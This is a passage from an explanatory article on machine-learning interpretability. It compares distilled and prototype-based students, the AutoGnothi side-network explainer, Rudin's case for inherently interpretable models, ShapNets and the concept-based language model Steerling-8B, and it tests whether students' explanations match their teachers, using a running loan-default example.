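So each position has its own score for each class, and a single run of the network gives a coarse map of which parts of the picture contributed to the prediction. The class vectors make poor prototypes, though, because their cosine similarity to pictures of their own class averages about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 when k-means finds one prototype per class.

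Boubekki and Clemmensen measured accuracy with a 34-layer network on handwritten digits, a set of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (STL10), and photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet is an earlier design that learns its prototypes during training:

| Model | Digits | STL10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
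| Prototypes for positions, last block of layers | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Prototypes for positions, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

KMEx lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but it explains only the last step, not the 34 layers that determine which birds look alike. The methods in the last two rows go further into the network. They match each position in the picture to a prototype and predict the class whose prototypes occur most often, so the user sees which parts of the bird matched which prototypes. Including earlier layers gives a finer map but lowers accuracy on birds by 26 percentage points.

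These students are somewhat interpretable but not lighter, because every prediction still needs a full run of the encoder, plus a little computation to compare one vector with a thousand prototypes. They do avoid the hundreds of further runs that LIME would need, but LIME gives a different kind of explanation by identifying which parts of the picture raised the score when present. Boubekki and Clemmensen's experiments measure accuracy and how well the prototypes match the data, but not speed.

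Ras and colleagues warn that a distilled model can't give deep insight into how the original network represents its data. Prototypes are a partial exception, because they lie among the network's internal vectors and show which cases it treats as similar.

### AutoGnothi: explanations from a side network

All the students described so far make their own predictions, which can differ from the original network's. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) avoids this by leaving the original network unchanged. Its method, AutoGnothi, adds a small side network that estimates Shapley values while the original makes its prediction.

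The original is a transformer with, say, twelve blocks of layers. For each block, the side network has a narrower one that receives a compressed copy of the main block's output. With the usual setting for photographs, the main network passes on 768 numbers for each image patch and the side network passes on 96. A block's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a side block an eighth as wide has about a 64th of the parameters. For an 85.8-million-parameter classifier, the side blocks have 1.34 million parameters in total. The twelve connections add 0.88 million, bringing the total to 2.2 million, which matches the published size of the side network before it gets its explanation layers.

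Training has two stages. First, a side network learns to reproduce the classifier's original probabilities when random patches of the picture are missing. A second side network then starts from the first one's parameters, gets a new set of final layers, and learns to output Shapley values with the same objective as FastSHAP. The classifier's own parameters stay frozen throughout, so the training signal doesn't pass back through the large network, which saves memory.

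The main comparison is with ViT-Shapley, an earlier explainer for transformers that trains a separate network slightly larger than the classifier. These are the results for a mid-sized classifier on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes:

| | ViT-Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to train for the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Memory for training the explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
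| Operations to predict and explain | 74.9 billion | 34.7 billion |
| Time to predict and explain | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.812 | 0.795 |

The classifier's accuracy stays at 99.4% because nothing in it has changed. The combined model has only 3% more parameters than the classifier alone. Time savings are smaller for small networks. For the smallest classifier, operations fall by 54% but time falls by only 22%, presumably because fixed overheads matter more. For BERT on restaurant and business reviews, time falls by 29%, from 167 to 119 milliseconds.

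AutoGnothi's explanations are about as good as ViT-Shapley's. AutoGnothi has the better deletion score in all seven combinations of model and dataset, but the better insertion score only in the one shown above. The insertion test also separates methods poorly here, since a random patch order already scores 0.958 on both tests. Both tests use a model trained to cope with missing patches, not the original classifier.

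Two variants in the paper show how much the choice of shared layers matters. One freezes the whole classifier and trains only a new explanation head on top of its last layer. Its insertion score falls by 0.038 and its deletion score rises by 0.141, leaving both close to those of a random order. The other trains the shared layers for prediction and explanation together. Its explanations are just as poor, and the classifier's accuracy drops by 4.0%, because the two tasks often require opposite changes to the parameters. The paper adds that joint training leaves no guarantee that the explanation still concerns the same model.

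*Gnothi Seauton* describes its explanations as theoretically guaranteed. The guarantee is a bound on the average error of the scores for *d* patches:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi\|_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L - L^*)}$$

$H_{d-1}$ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*d* − 1), *L* is the explainer's training objective, and *L\** is the value that exact Shapley values would reach. With 196 patches, an error below 0.05 requires *L* to be within about 0.0002 of *L\**. But nobody can compute *L\** without the exact Shapley values, so a user can't check whether a trained explainer meets the condition. The bound also applies to the Shapley values of the first side network, which only approximates the classifier on incomplete pictures.

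The AutoGnothi paper calls the result a self-interpretable model. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for models designed to make their recognition process transparent, and calls a method post-hoc if it explains a trained model without altering it. AutoGnothi is post-hoc by this definition. Nobody can follow how the transformer reaches its prediction or how the side network reaches its scores, so AutoGnothi produces a fast explanation, not an interpretable model. It shares the main weakness of other amortised explainers, which is that a wrong explanation looks the same as a right one.

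The paper times AutoGnothi only against ViT-Shapley, which is also fast once trained, but its published settings allow a rough comparison with perturbation. The first training stage goes through 9,469 pictures 50 times. The second goes through them 100 times with 16 masked copies of each, bringing the total to about 15.6 million runs. A perturbation method that uses 1,000 runs per explanation would reach that total after about 15,600 explanations, more than the 13,394 pictures in ImageNette. If 196 patches require 10,000 runs for a stable result, the break-even point falls to about 1,560 explanations. These figures leave out the computation for updating parameters.

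### Accuracy and explanation time together

Self-distillation promises much faster explanations for a small loss of accuracy, and testing that promise takes both measurements on the same task. Few of the papers give both:

| Method and data | Original or guiding network | Student | Time reported | Timed against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISK-CSV, nurses' notes | 66.5% | 72.2% | 0.007 s to predict | Its transformer teacher, 0.085 s |
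| SEE-Net, flowers | AUC 0.927 | AUC 0.901 | Training only | Other networks' training |
| SEE-Net, CIFAR-10 | AUC 0.859 | AUC 0.775 | None | None |
| Flattening and pruning to two neurons, home loans | 75.3% | 75.9% | None | None |
| KMEx, birds | 79.1% | 78.6% | None | None |
| Prototypes from three blocks, birds | 79.1% | 52.8% | None | None |
| AutoGnothi, ImageNette | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.053 s to predict and explain | ViT-Shapley, 0.095 s |

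DISK-CSV and AutoGnothi come closest, and neither loses accuracy in these tests. But the DISK-CSV timings are for predictions rather than explanations, and AutoGnothi is compared with another trained explainer. Neither paper times its method against running LIME or KernelSHAP on the original network, which is the computation a lender would want to avoid.

Every method in the table is likely to be much faster than perturbation, since each needs about one run where LIME needs hundreds or thousands. The loss of accuracy is harder to predict, ranging from zero to 26 percentage points depending on how much of the original network's processing the student replaces with something readable. For tabular data like the lender's, Knauth's two-neuron network is the most encouraging result, because it is small enough to read and accurate enough to make the decisions itself.

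## Using an interpretable model for the predictions themselves

Knauth's two-neuron network started out as a larger network, but a lender could instead train an interpretable model from the start and use it to decide every application. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this should be normal practice for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. The lender then has no black box to explain, so it avoids both the extra computation of perturbation and the risk that a stand-in model misrepresents the black box.

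### Why Rudin rejects explanations of black boxes

Suppose the lender distils its network into a small tree and uses the tree to explain refusals. If the tree matches the network for every possible applicant, the lender can use the tree alone. Otherwise, the tree misdescribes the network's decisions for some applicants, and nobody can tell from a single explanation whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin points out that a tree agreeing with the network on 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, which is a reason to distrust both models.

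When a lender uses the tree itself to make decisions, the branch an applicant follows is the calculation that produced the decision. Reading it takes no further model runs, and it always matches the decision. The tree may still mispredict whether she would repay, but staff can see which rule led to the mistake.

This argument is strongest against substitute models. TreeSHAP also explains black boxes, but it computes exact Shapley values for the original ensemble rather than an imperfect copy. Rudin objects that attributions can leave out too much. In her example, two saliency maps highlight the parts of a husky photograph that an image classifier relied on. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so they don't show why the classifier would choose either label.

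Rudin's best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. For the same task, an algorithm called CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates. The rules also need fewer inputs, so clerks have fewer chances to make a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

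The comparison shows that a secret, complicated score is not necessarily better than a short public one. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified cases}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

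With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a fourth rule only if the rule prevents at least one error per hundred cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS rules out most of them and found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. This approach therefore moves computation from explanation to training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train.

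### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, and she argues this most firmly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Her theoretical reason is that a finite dataset usually allows many different models to predict almost equally well, a collection she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though that model may be hard to find.

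She also thinks that tests on fixed datasets understate the benefit of interpretable models, because people who understand a model can use it to improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

One of Rudin's examples resembles our lender's problem. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and other models on FICO's data.

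More recent tests often use the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It predicts with

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a selected pair. The pairs let it represent interactions that a purely additive model misses.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to predict which of them had ever had a heart attack. They compared ten models using 37 features, including two tabular foundation models. These are large pretrained networks that take a new table's training cases as part of their input. The results for six of the ten are:

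| Model | AUC | Seconds to score 88,413 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 | |
| EBM | 0.8430 | 0.1 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 0.8430 | |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 0.8439 | |
| TabPFN v2, foundation model | 0.8395 | 642.5 |
| TabICL, foundation model | 0.8440 | 1,153.8 |

The EBM is within 0.001 of the best model and more than 10,000 times faster. TabICL takes about 13 milliseconds per person, so explaining one of its predictions with 1,000 perturbations would take about 13 seconds at that rate. The EBM's explanation consists of values it has already looked up to make the prediction.

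But logistic regression is also within 0.004 of the best model, so these data contain few complicated patterns for a black box to learn. The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model, since all ten models had already lost about 0.05 when Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that partly revealed the diagnosis.

The models also resemble Rudin's Rashomon set, in that similarly accurate models can give the same person quite different risk estimates. The foundation models were about as accurate as the EBM, but their predictions correlated with the EBM's at only 0.83, compared with about 0.99 for the boosted trees.

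A broader test, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), ranked six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the best average rank (2.75), followed by two boosted-tree programs, LightGBM (2.80) and XGBoost (3.20). On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM's average AUC was slightly higher than the EBM's, 0.9094 compared with 0.9080. The EBM's overall lead partly reflects the 16 synthetic datasets, where it scored 0.9350 and the boosted trees scored about 0.930.

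It isn't clear that foundation models have widened the gap. TabICL's advantage of 0.001 in the heart study is negligible, and TabPFN v2 was at a disadvantage there because it used only samples of 10,000 training cases at a time. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tested an EBM on a public collection of regression datasets, using feature pairs chosen with the help of foundation models. This EBM ranked above XGBoost, but the paper reports that it narrowed the gap to black boxes without closing it. TabPFN also beat a single lasso in the tests of local distillation, but a lasso is a weaker competitor than an EBM.

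These results depend on accepting an EBM as interpretable. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that an EBM's pairwise surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. He restricts each surface to a simple asymmetric bell shape. On six benchmarks, his models were about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairwise terms.

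Simpler models do seem to predict less well. In the 40-dataset test, two more compact interpretable models scored on average 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points lower than the EBM and the boosted trees (a point is 0.01). The gap can be much larger on particular tasks, such as letter recognition, where the distilled logic network did much worse than its teacher. For a typical lending table, the evidence supports Rudin if the lender is satisfied with an EBM, but less so if every applicant must be able to follow the whole model.

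### Networks that compute their own Shapley values

An additive model gives exact Shapley values along with its prediction, because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. Images are harder, since a single pixel means little without its neighbours. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) therefore builds networks called ShapNets from small functions that each depend on only two to four features.

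Each function sits inside a Shapley module, which computes the features' Shapley values directly. With two features and reference values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first feature's value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\big]$$

Suppose a module has learned the four outputs that the lender's network gave for an applicant with average income. These were 0.30 with neither problem, 0.36 with only her debt, 0.48 with only her missed payments and 0.66 with both. Debt raises the output by 0.06 on its own and by 0.18 when added to missed payments, so the module gives it the average, 0.12. Missed payments raise the output by 0.18 on their own and by 0.30 when added to debt, so they get 0.24. The module passes on these two scores instead of the single output 0.66, and they add up to the rise of 0.36 above the reference case.

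A shallow ShapNet adds up the scores from many such modules to make its prediction. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its parts' Shapley values, so adding up the modules' values gives exact Shapley values for the whole network. With twenty features and a module for every pair, there are 190 modules and 760 evaluations of small functions, compared with more than a million evaluations of a whole model. But a network with only pairwise modules can't represent an effect that depends on three features together.

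Deep ShapNets overcome this by feeding the scores from one layer of modules into the next and changing the pairs each time. With 16 features, four layers of eight pairs are enough for every feature to interact with every other. The final scores still add up to the output, and a feature at its reference value still gets zero. But the scores are no longer guaranteed to be Shapley values, because each layer divides credit among the previous layer's scores rather than the original inputs.

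The modules replace the multiplications in a convolutional network, the standard type of network for images. Wang and colleagues report performance comparable to that of other deep networks. They can also train the network to produce sparse or smooth explanations, because the scores are part of its calculation.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe many other designs, including networks that output a weighted sum of features with weights that change from case to case. They warn that computing these weights in a separate part of the network doesn't make them meaningful. A weight can depend on complicated combinations of other features, so some designs force it to stay close to the gradient.

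Rudin expects that image networks can be interpretable without losing accuracy, and cites prototype networks that were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Later results are less encouraging. ProtoPNet, one of the designs she had in mind, was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in the bird test described earlier.

### Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in concepts

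Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters. Their model, Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. Before it chooses a token, it splits its internal vector *h* into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts with names, such as a topic or a tone. $\hat u$ is a similar sum for concepts that the model found without labels, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The logit of a possible token *y* is then

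$$\text{logit}(y) = w_y\cdot\hat k \;+\; w_y\cdot\hat u \;+\; w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where $w_y$ is the vector for that token. Suppose the word "default" gets a logit of 6.0, of which 2.5 comes from a concept for consumer credit. Deleting that concept's term lowers the logit to exactly 3.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each logit.

The model also has ways to trace an answer to the prompt and to its training data, but they work differently:

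| Attribution to | How Steerling-8B computes it | Extra computation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Reads the terms of the sum | Almost none | Doesn't explain why a concept became active |
| Words in the prompt | Integrated gradients, starting from masked tokens | A forward and backward pass for each step | Approximates the effect of removing a word |
| Training text | Searches about 11 billion passages for similar ones | One search | Shows similarity, not influence |

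So only the concept scores come from the ordinary forward pass. Attribution to the prompt still takes repeated passes, as it would for an ordinary model. Steerling-8B has one advantage here because it saw masked tokens throughout its training. Masking a word therefore doesn't create a strange input, whereas LIME creates one when it paints over half a photograph.

Training the model required labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. Madsen and colleagues built a system that assigned over 33,000 concepts automatically. Eight people rated the names of 34 concepts against lists of typical words, and the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only about one concept in a thousand.

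Concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the base model's predictions. This includes unnamed concepts, so the share from named ones must be lower. Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100%, but when Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, it reduced capability enough that they kept the residual. The transformer that produces *h* also remains opaque, and they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

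Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary models and versions with concepts across a thousandfold range of computing budgets to measure how much concepts hurt performance. They conclude that concepts cause a small shift in how performance scales, and that this shift doesn't grow with model size. The evidence for large models is indirect. The concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling-8B, and they acknowledge that this handicaps the small models and makes later improvement look faster. Their best forecast for Steerling-8B's loss was 2.61, slightly better than the actual loss of 2.72.

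An ordinary eight-billion-parameter model with the same training would give a clearer answer, but the main comparison is with other developers' models. These are average scores in percent on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
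| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the base model comes within about 10% of its peers' average, and the table gives 11%. After instruction training, the shortfall grows to 26%. Training the other models took 2 to 16 times as much computation, so part of the gap comes from less training rather than from interpretability, but the table doesn't show how much. The peers are also small models from 2025 or earlier, well behind today's best.

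With more computation, the models recognised concepts more accurately, relied less on the residual, and linked concepts more closely to fitting words. Users can change what the model writes by strengthening a concept. In one test of the model before its final training stages, strengthening a concept raised its presence from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a score of 0.91 but produced better text.

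### Reasons to keep the black box

For work with language, the most capable model available may be a black box. A company that needs the best summaries of its contracts can't get them from Steerling-8B, even if an equally good interpretable model could exist. Rudin replies that an interpretable model can often find the same patterns if its designers work hard enough. She accepts that this takes expertise many organisations lack, but argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

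In other cases the model belongs to someone else. A defendant with a high COMPAS score needs to know how COMPAS scored him, and he can't learn that from the three rules CORELS produced. Owners also have little reason to publish a model if they charge for each prediction. Rudin sees this as the one major obstacle that only policy can remove, and proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

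*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version, in which the user of the black box must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever be allowed in these decisions. Such a proof would be very hard to give, since a failed search may only mean that nobody searched well enough. Rudin's weaker proposal is easier to apply because it only requires organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others can judge whether the black box is worth using.

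### Training on a teacher or on the true labels

A lender that wants an interpretable model to make its decisions can train it on past outcomes or on a black box's predictions. Only accuracy matters here, because the model no longer has to explain the black box.

A teacher helps most when the labels are few or noisy. Suppose 20% of the applicants on one branch of a tree will default. Each label is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a default rate estimated from the labels of 100 past applicants has a standard error of 0.04. The teacher was also trained on similar applicants from other branches, so its estimate may be off by only 0.02. With 10,000 applicants on the branch, the standard error from the labels falls to 0.004, and a teacher that is still off by 0.02 makes the student worse. The labels and the teacher are equally accurate at 0.16/0.02² = 400 applicants.

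Earlier experiments had mixed results. Distillation helped the logic networks slightly and the small model for financial tweets a little more, but it made some simple image classifiers worse. Seo and Li believe that poor training limits simple models more than their form does, which would leave room for a teacher to help. But a teacher can't make an additive model represent an interaction, and it can add little to an EBM that already matches the best black box.

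A teacher's estimates for refused applicants, who have no true labels, need more caution. If the teacher learned only from accepted applicants, these estimates are extrapolations, and the student will copy any mistakes in them.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* makes more limited use of a teacher. It extracts from the foundation model only which features interact, and its comparison with XGBoost used just four interactions. The additive model then learns the size of each effect from the data, so a teacher that misjudges an applicant's risk can still help if it captures that debt matters more after a missed payment.

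## Whether an explanation of the student is true of the original

A lender that still makes decisions with its network but explains refusals through a distilled student needs the student to rely on the same factors as the network. Matching outputs don't guarantee this, as in the earlier overdraft example.

### Equal outputs from different features

Suppose the lender's network computes the probability of default from an applicant's missed payments, *m*, and ignores the number of months she was overdrawn, *o*:

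$$f = 0.30 + 0.10\,m$$

Suppose also that every past applicant was overdrawn in exactly as many months as she missed payments, so *m* = *o* throughout the data. A linear student can then divide the effect between the two features in any proportion *w*:

$$g = 0.30 + 0.10\,\big[w\,m + (1-w)\,o\big]$$

The gap between the two models is

$$f - g = 0.10\,(1-w)(m-o)$$

which is zero for every past applicant, whatever *w* is. Distillation on these applicants can't determine *w*, even with perfect training and millions of cases. If training penalises large squared coefficients, the student settles on *w* = ½.

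Take an applicant with three missed payments and three months overdrawn, and compare her with someone who has neither:

| Model | Output | Score for missed payments | Score for overdrafts | Output without the overdrafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Student, *w* = ½ | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Student, *w* = 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The lender refuses anyone above 0.5. Both students wrongly imply that she would be approved if she had no overdrafts.

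The last column uses a combination that no past applicant had. Perturbation methods depend on such mixed cases, whereas distillation usually compares the student with the network only on real ones. If the two models' outputs differ by at most ε on every mixed case for an applicant, each feature's Shapley value differs between the models by at most 2ε, because it is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. Close agreement on real cases alone does not guarantee this bound.

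The lender can therefore improve the student by having the network label some mixed cases too. Labeling one for each of 100,000 past applications takes another 200 seconds and, in this example, forces *w* to 1. The extra labels help less when the student is too simple to imitate the network on either kind of case.

Which of two features a model uses can matter even if the two have always varied together. An applicant who acts on her explanation can change one without changing the other, and the features can also stop varying together when different kinds of people apply.

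Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, tested a real case of this kind. In their training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Their teacher had learned, with human guidance, to rely on the bird instead of the background. A student distilled in the ordinary way agreed with the teacher on 95.5% of new photographs with the usual backgrounds, but on only 61.8% when the backgrounds were swapped; random guessing would give 50%.

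The student classified only 31.1% of the swapped photographs correctly, so the student and teacher must have shared mistakes on at least 30.7% of them. The teacher was probably still using the background to some extent too.

### How often students match their teachers' outputs

Stanton and colleagues, in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled image classifiers into students of the same design, which could in principle copy their teachers perfectly. Agreement between student and teacher exceeded 99% for a small network that classified handwritten digits, given enough images. For a 56-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data.

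One possible cause is that the training images don't contain enough information to identify the teacher, as in the overdraft example. More varied images did help, but the best result was 86%, with a group of five networks as the teacher. Raising the temperature alone gave 84.5%.

The larger problem was that students failed to match their teachers even on the images they trained on. For a 20-layer network, agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's own. When the teacher's parameters made up 37.5% of the blend, agreement reached nearly 100%, but at 25% or less, training still ended at a poor solution. Ordinary training therefore failed to find a perfect copy of the teacher even though one existed.

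Some interpretable students avoid this difficulty. Fitting a linear model by least squares can't get stuck in a poor solution, so any disagreement with the teacher comes from the model's limited form or from the data.

High agreement can also be misleading. If the lender's network is right about 80% of applicants and an unrelated model about 82%, the two must agree on at least 62%, because both are right about at least that many. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained another student on a different teacher. Its agreement with the first teacher was often nearly as high as that of the first teacher's own student.

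Later results on what distillation transfers are more favourable. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students a tenth of the teacher's training photographs. Students reached 60.8% accuracy when they learned from the teacher's outputs, compared with 35.4% when they learned from labels. Softening the labels without a teacher added 0.4 points, so the benefit came from information specific to the teacher's outputs.

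*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured agreement directly, by comparing the full output probabilities of models that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation reduced the divergence between teacher and student for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average, and reduced it least for the shallowest students. Where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes, which made it less accurate but a better explanation of the teacher.

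*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which student language models kept their accuracy but lost reasoning patterns that their teachers showed. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a preserved test score shouldn't count by default as evidence that distillation succeeded.

### Whether the attributions match

How often a student matches the original model's predictions is a weak guide to how well it explains them, whether agreement is high or low. The linear student in *Distill n' Explain* found most of the right nodes on a graph where it matched only 86.6% of the network's predictions. Researchers have to compare the two models' attributions to learn whether the models rely on the same features.

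In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled the 152-layer image classifier ResNet-152 into the 34-layer ResNet-34. They varied the temperature and the weight α on the teacher's outputs, then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which coarsely shows the areas that mattered, and Guided Grad-CAM, which scores individual pixels.

They scored each heatmap against a hand-drawn outline of the object. The "mass" score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the outline. For the "rank" score, they took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has pixels, and counted the share inside. All figures are percentages except the temperature and α:

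| Temperature | α | Accuracy | Grad-CAM mass | Grad-CAM rank | Guided mass | Guided rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | | 73.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 16.1 | 15.9 |

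The heaviest weight on the teacher gave the lowest accuracy and the lowest score on all four measures. Every setting lowered the guided mass score. On two of the four measures, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 changed the score more than raising the weight α from 0.5 to 0.9, so the table only partly supports Czufarow and Babin's conclusion that the weight matters far more than the temperature.

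These differences may also be too small to interpret. The study reports no repeat runs, and the undistilled ResNet-34 has a Grad-CAM mass score of 6.3% instead of 9.2% in the study's comparison of other model pairs. That 2.9-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst settings in the table.

More importantly, localisation doesn't measure whether the student agrees with the teacher. If the teacher relies on a bird's beak and the student on its tail, both heatmaps lie inside the bird's outline but don't overlap. If the teacher relies on the water around the bird, a faithful student should too, and it would get a poor localisation score.

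Another of their pairs shows that a student's explanations can get worse at localisation while their scores move closer to the teacher's. They distilled a large vision transformer, whose mass scores were 10.0% with Grad-CAM and 3.2% with Guided Grad-CAM, into a smaller one. Distillation raised the student's Grad-CAM score from 5.2% to 10.0% and lowered its Guided Grad-CAM score from 6.9% to 3.2%, so it matched the teacher on both, although its fine-grained explanations localised less well than before. These scores are averages, so the two models' heatmaps could still differ on every image.

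In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) compared the teacher's and student's heatmaps for each of a set of small photographs that both models classified correctly. They checked whether the most important superpixels had scores of the same sign in both models. After ordinary distillation, the overlap was 68.3% for SHAP, 56.1% for Grad-CAM and 50.1% for LIME. The explanations for the same correct answer therefore often differed between the two models, though how much they differed depended on the explanation method.

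Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained linear students to imitate networks that assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes. When the diagnosis was an object stuck in the patient's airway, one network and its student both picked out a passage about a mucus plug. When it was depression, the network picked out a passage that mentioned an overdose, a suicide attempt and depression. The student picked out one about an evaluation by psychiatrists, which often goes along with depression but isn't a symptom of it. This mismatch doesn't prove that the student was wrong, because the network's passage comes from its attention weights, which can also be misleading.

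### Whether the same combinations of words matter

A student could give each word roughly the right score and still combine the words differently. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured this with interactions, the part of a model's output that appears only when a whole set of words *S* is present:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

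The interaction between two features is the output with both, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. At average income, the lender's network gave 0.66 with both debt and missed payments, 0.36 and 0.48 with only one of them, and 0.30 with neither, so their interaction is 0.66 − 0.36 − 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.12.

They distilled three language models with six methods each, using a set of 15,000 instructions. For each test instruction, they listed the strongest tenth of the teacher's interactions and the strongest tenth of the student's, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Two random lists would share 10%:

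| Teacher and student | Before distillation | Standard distillation | Lowest of six methods | Highest of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 to 0.1 billion parameters | 19.8% | 24.8% | 23.1% | 27.0% |
| OPT, 13 to 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 25.2% | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA, 13 to 7 billion | 21.4% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 31.6% |

Distillation nearly always increased the overlap, but even in the best case more than two-thirds of the teacher's strongest interactions were missing from the student's list. The measure doesn't account for direction, so a combination that raises the teacher's output and lowers the student's still counts as shared. Some of the increase may also have come from training on the instructions, because the students in the first column had none.

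Wang and colleagues describe distillation as a filter. Students had fewer strong interactions than before distillation, and were more likely to share the teacher's simple interactions than those involving many words. Across the distillation methods, students that shared more of the teacher's complex interactions also wrote better answers, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for simple interactions. All three model families date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current models.

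### Training the student to match explanations

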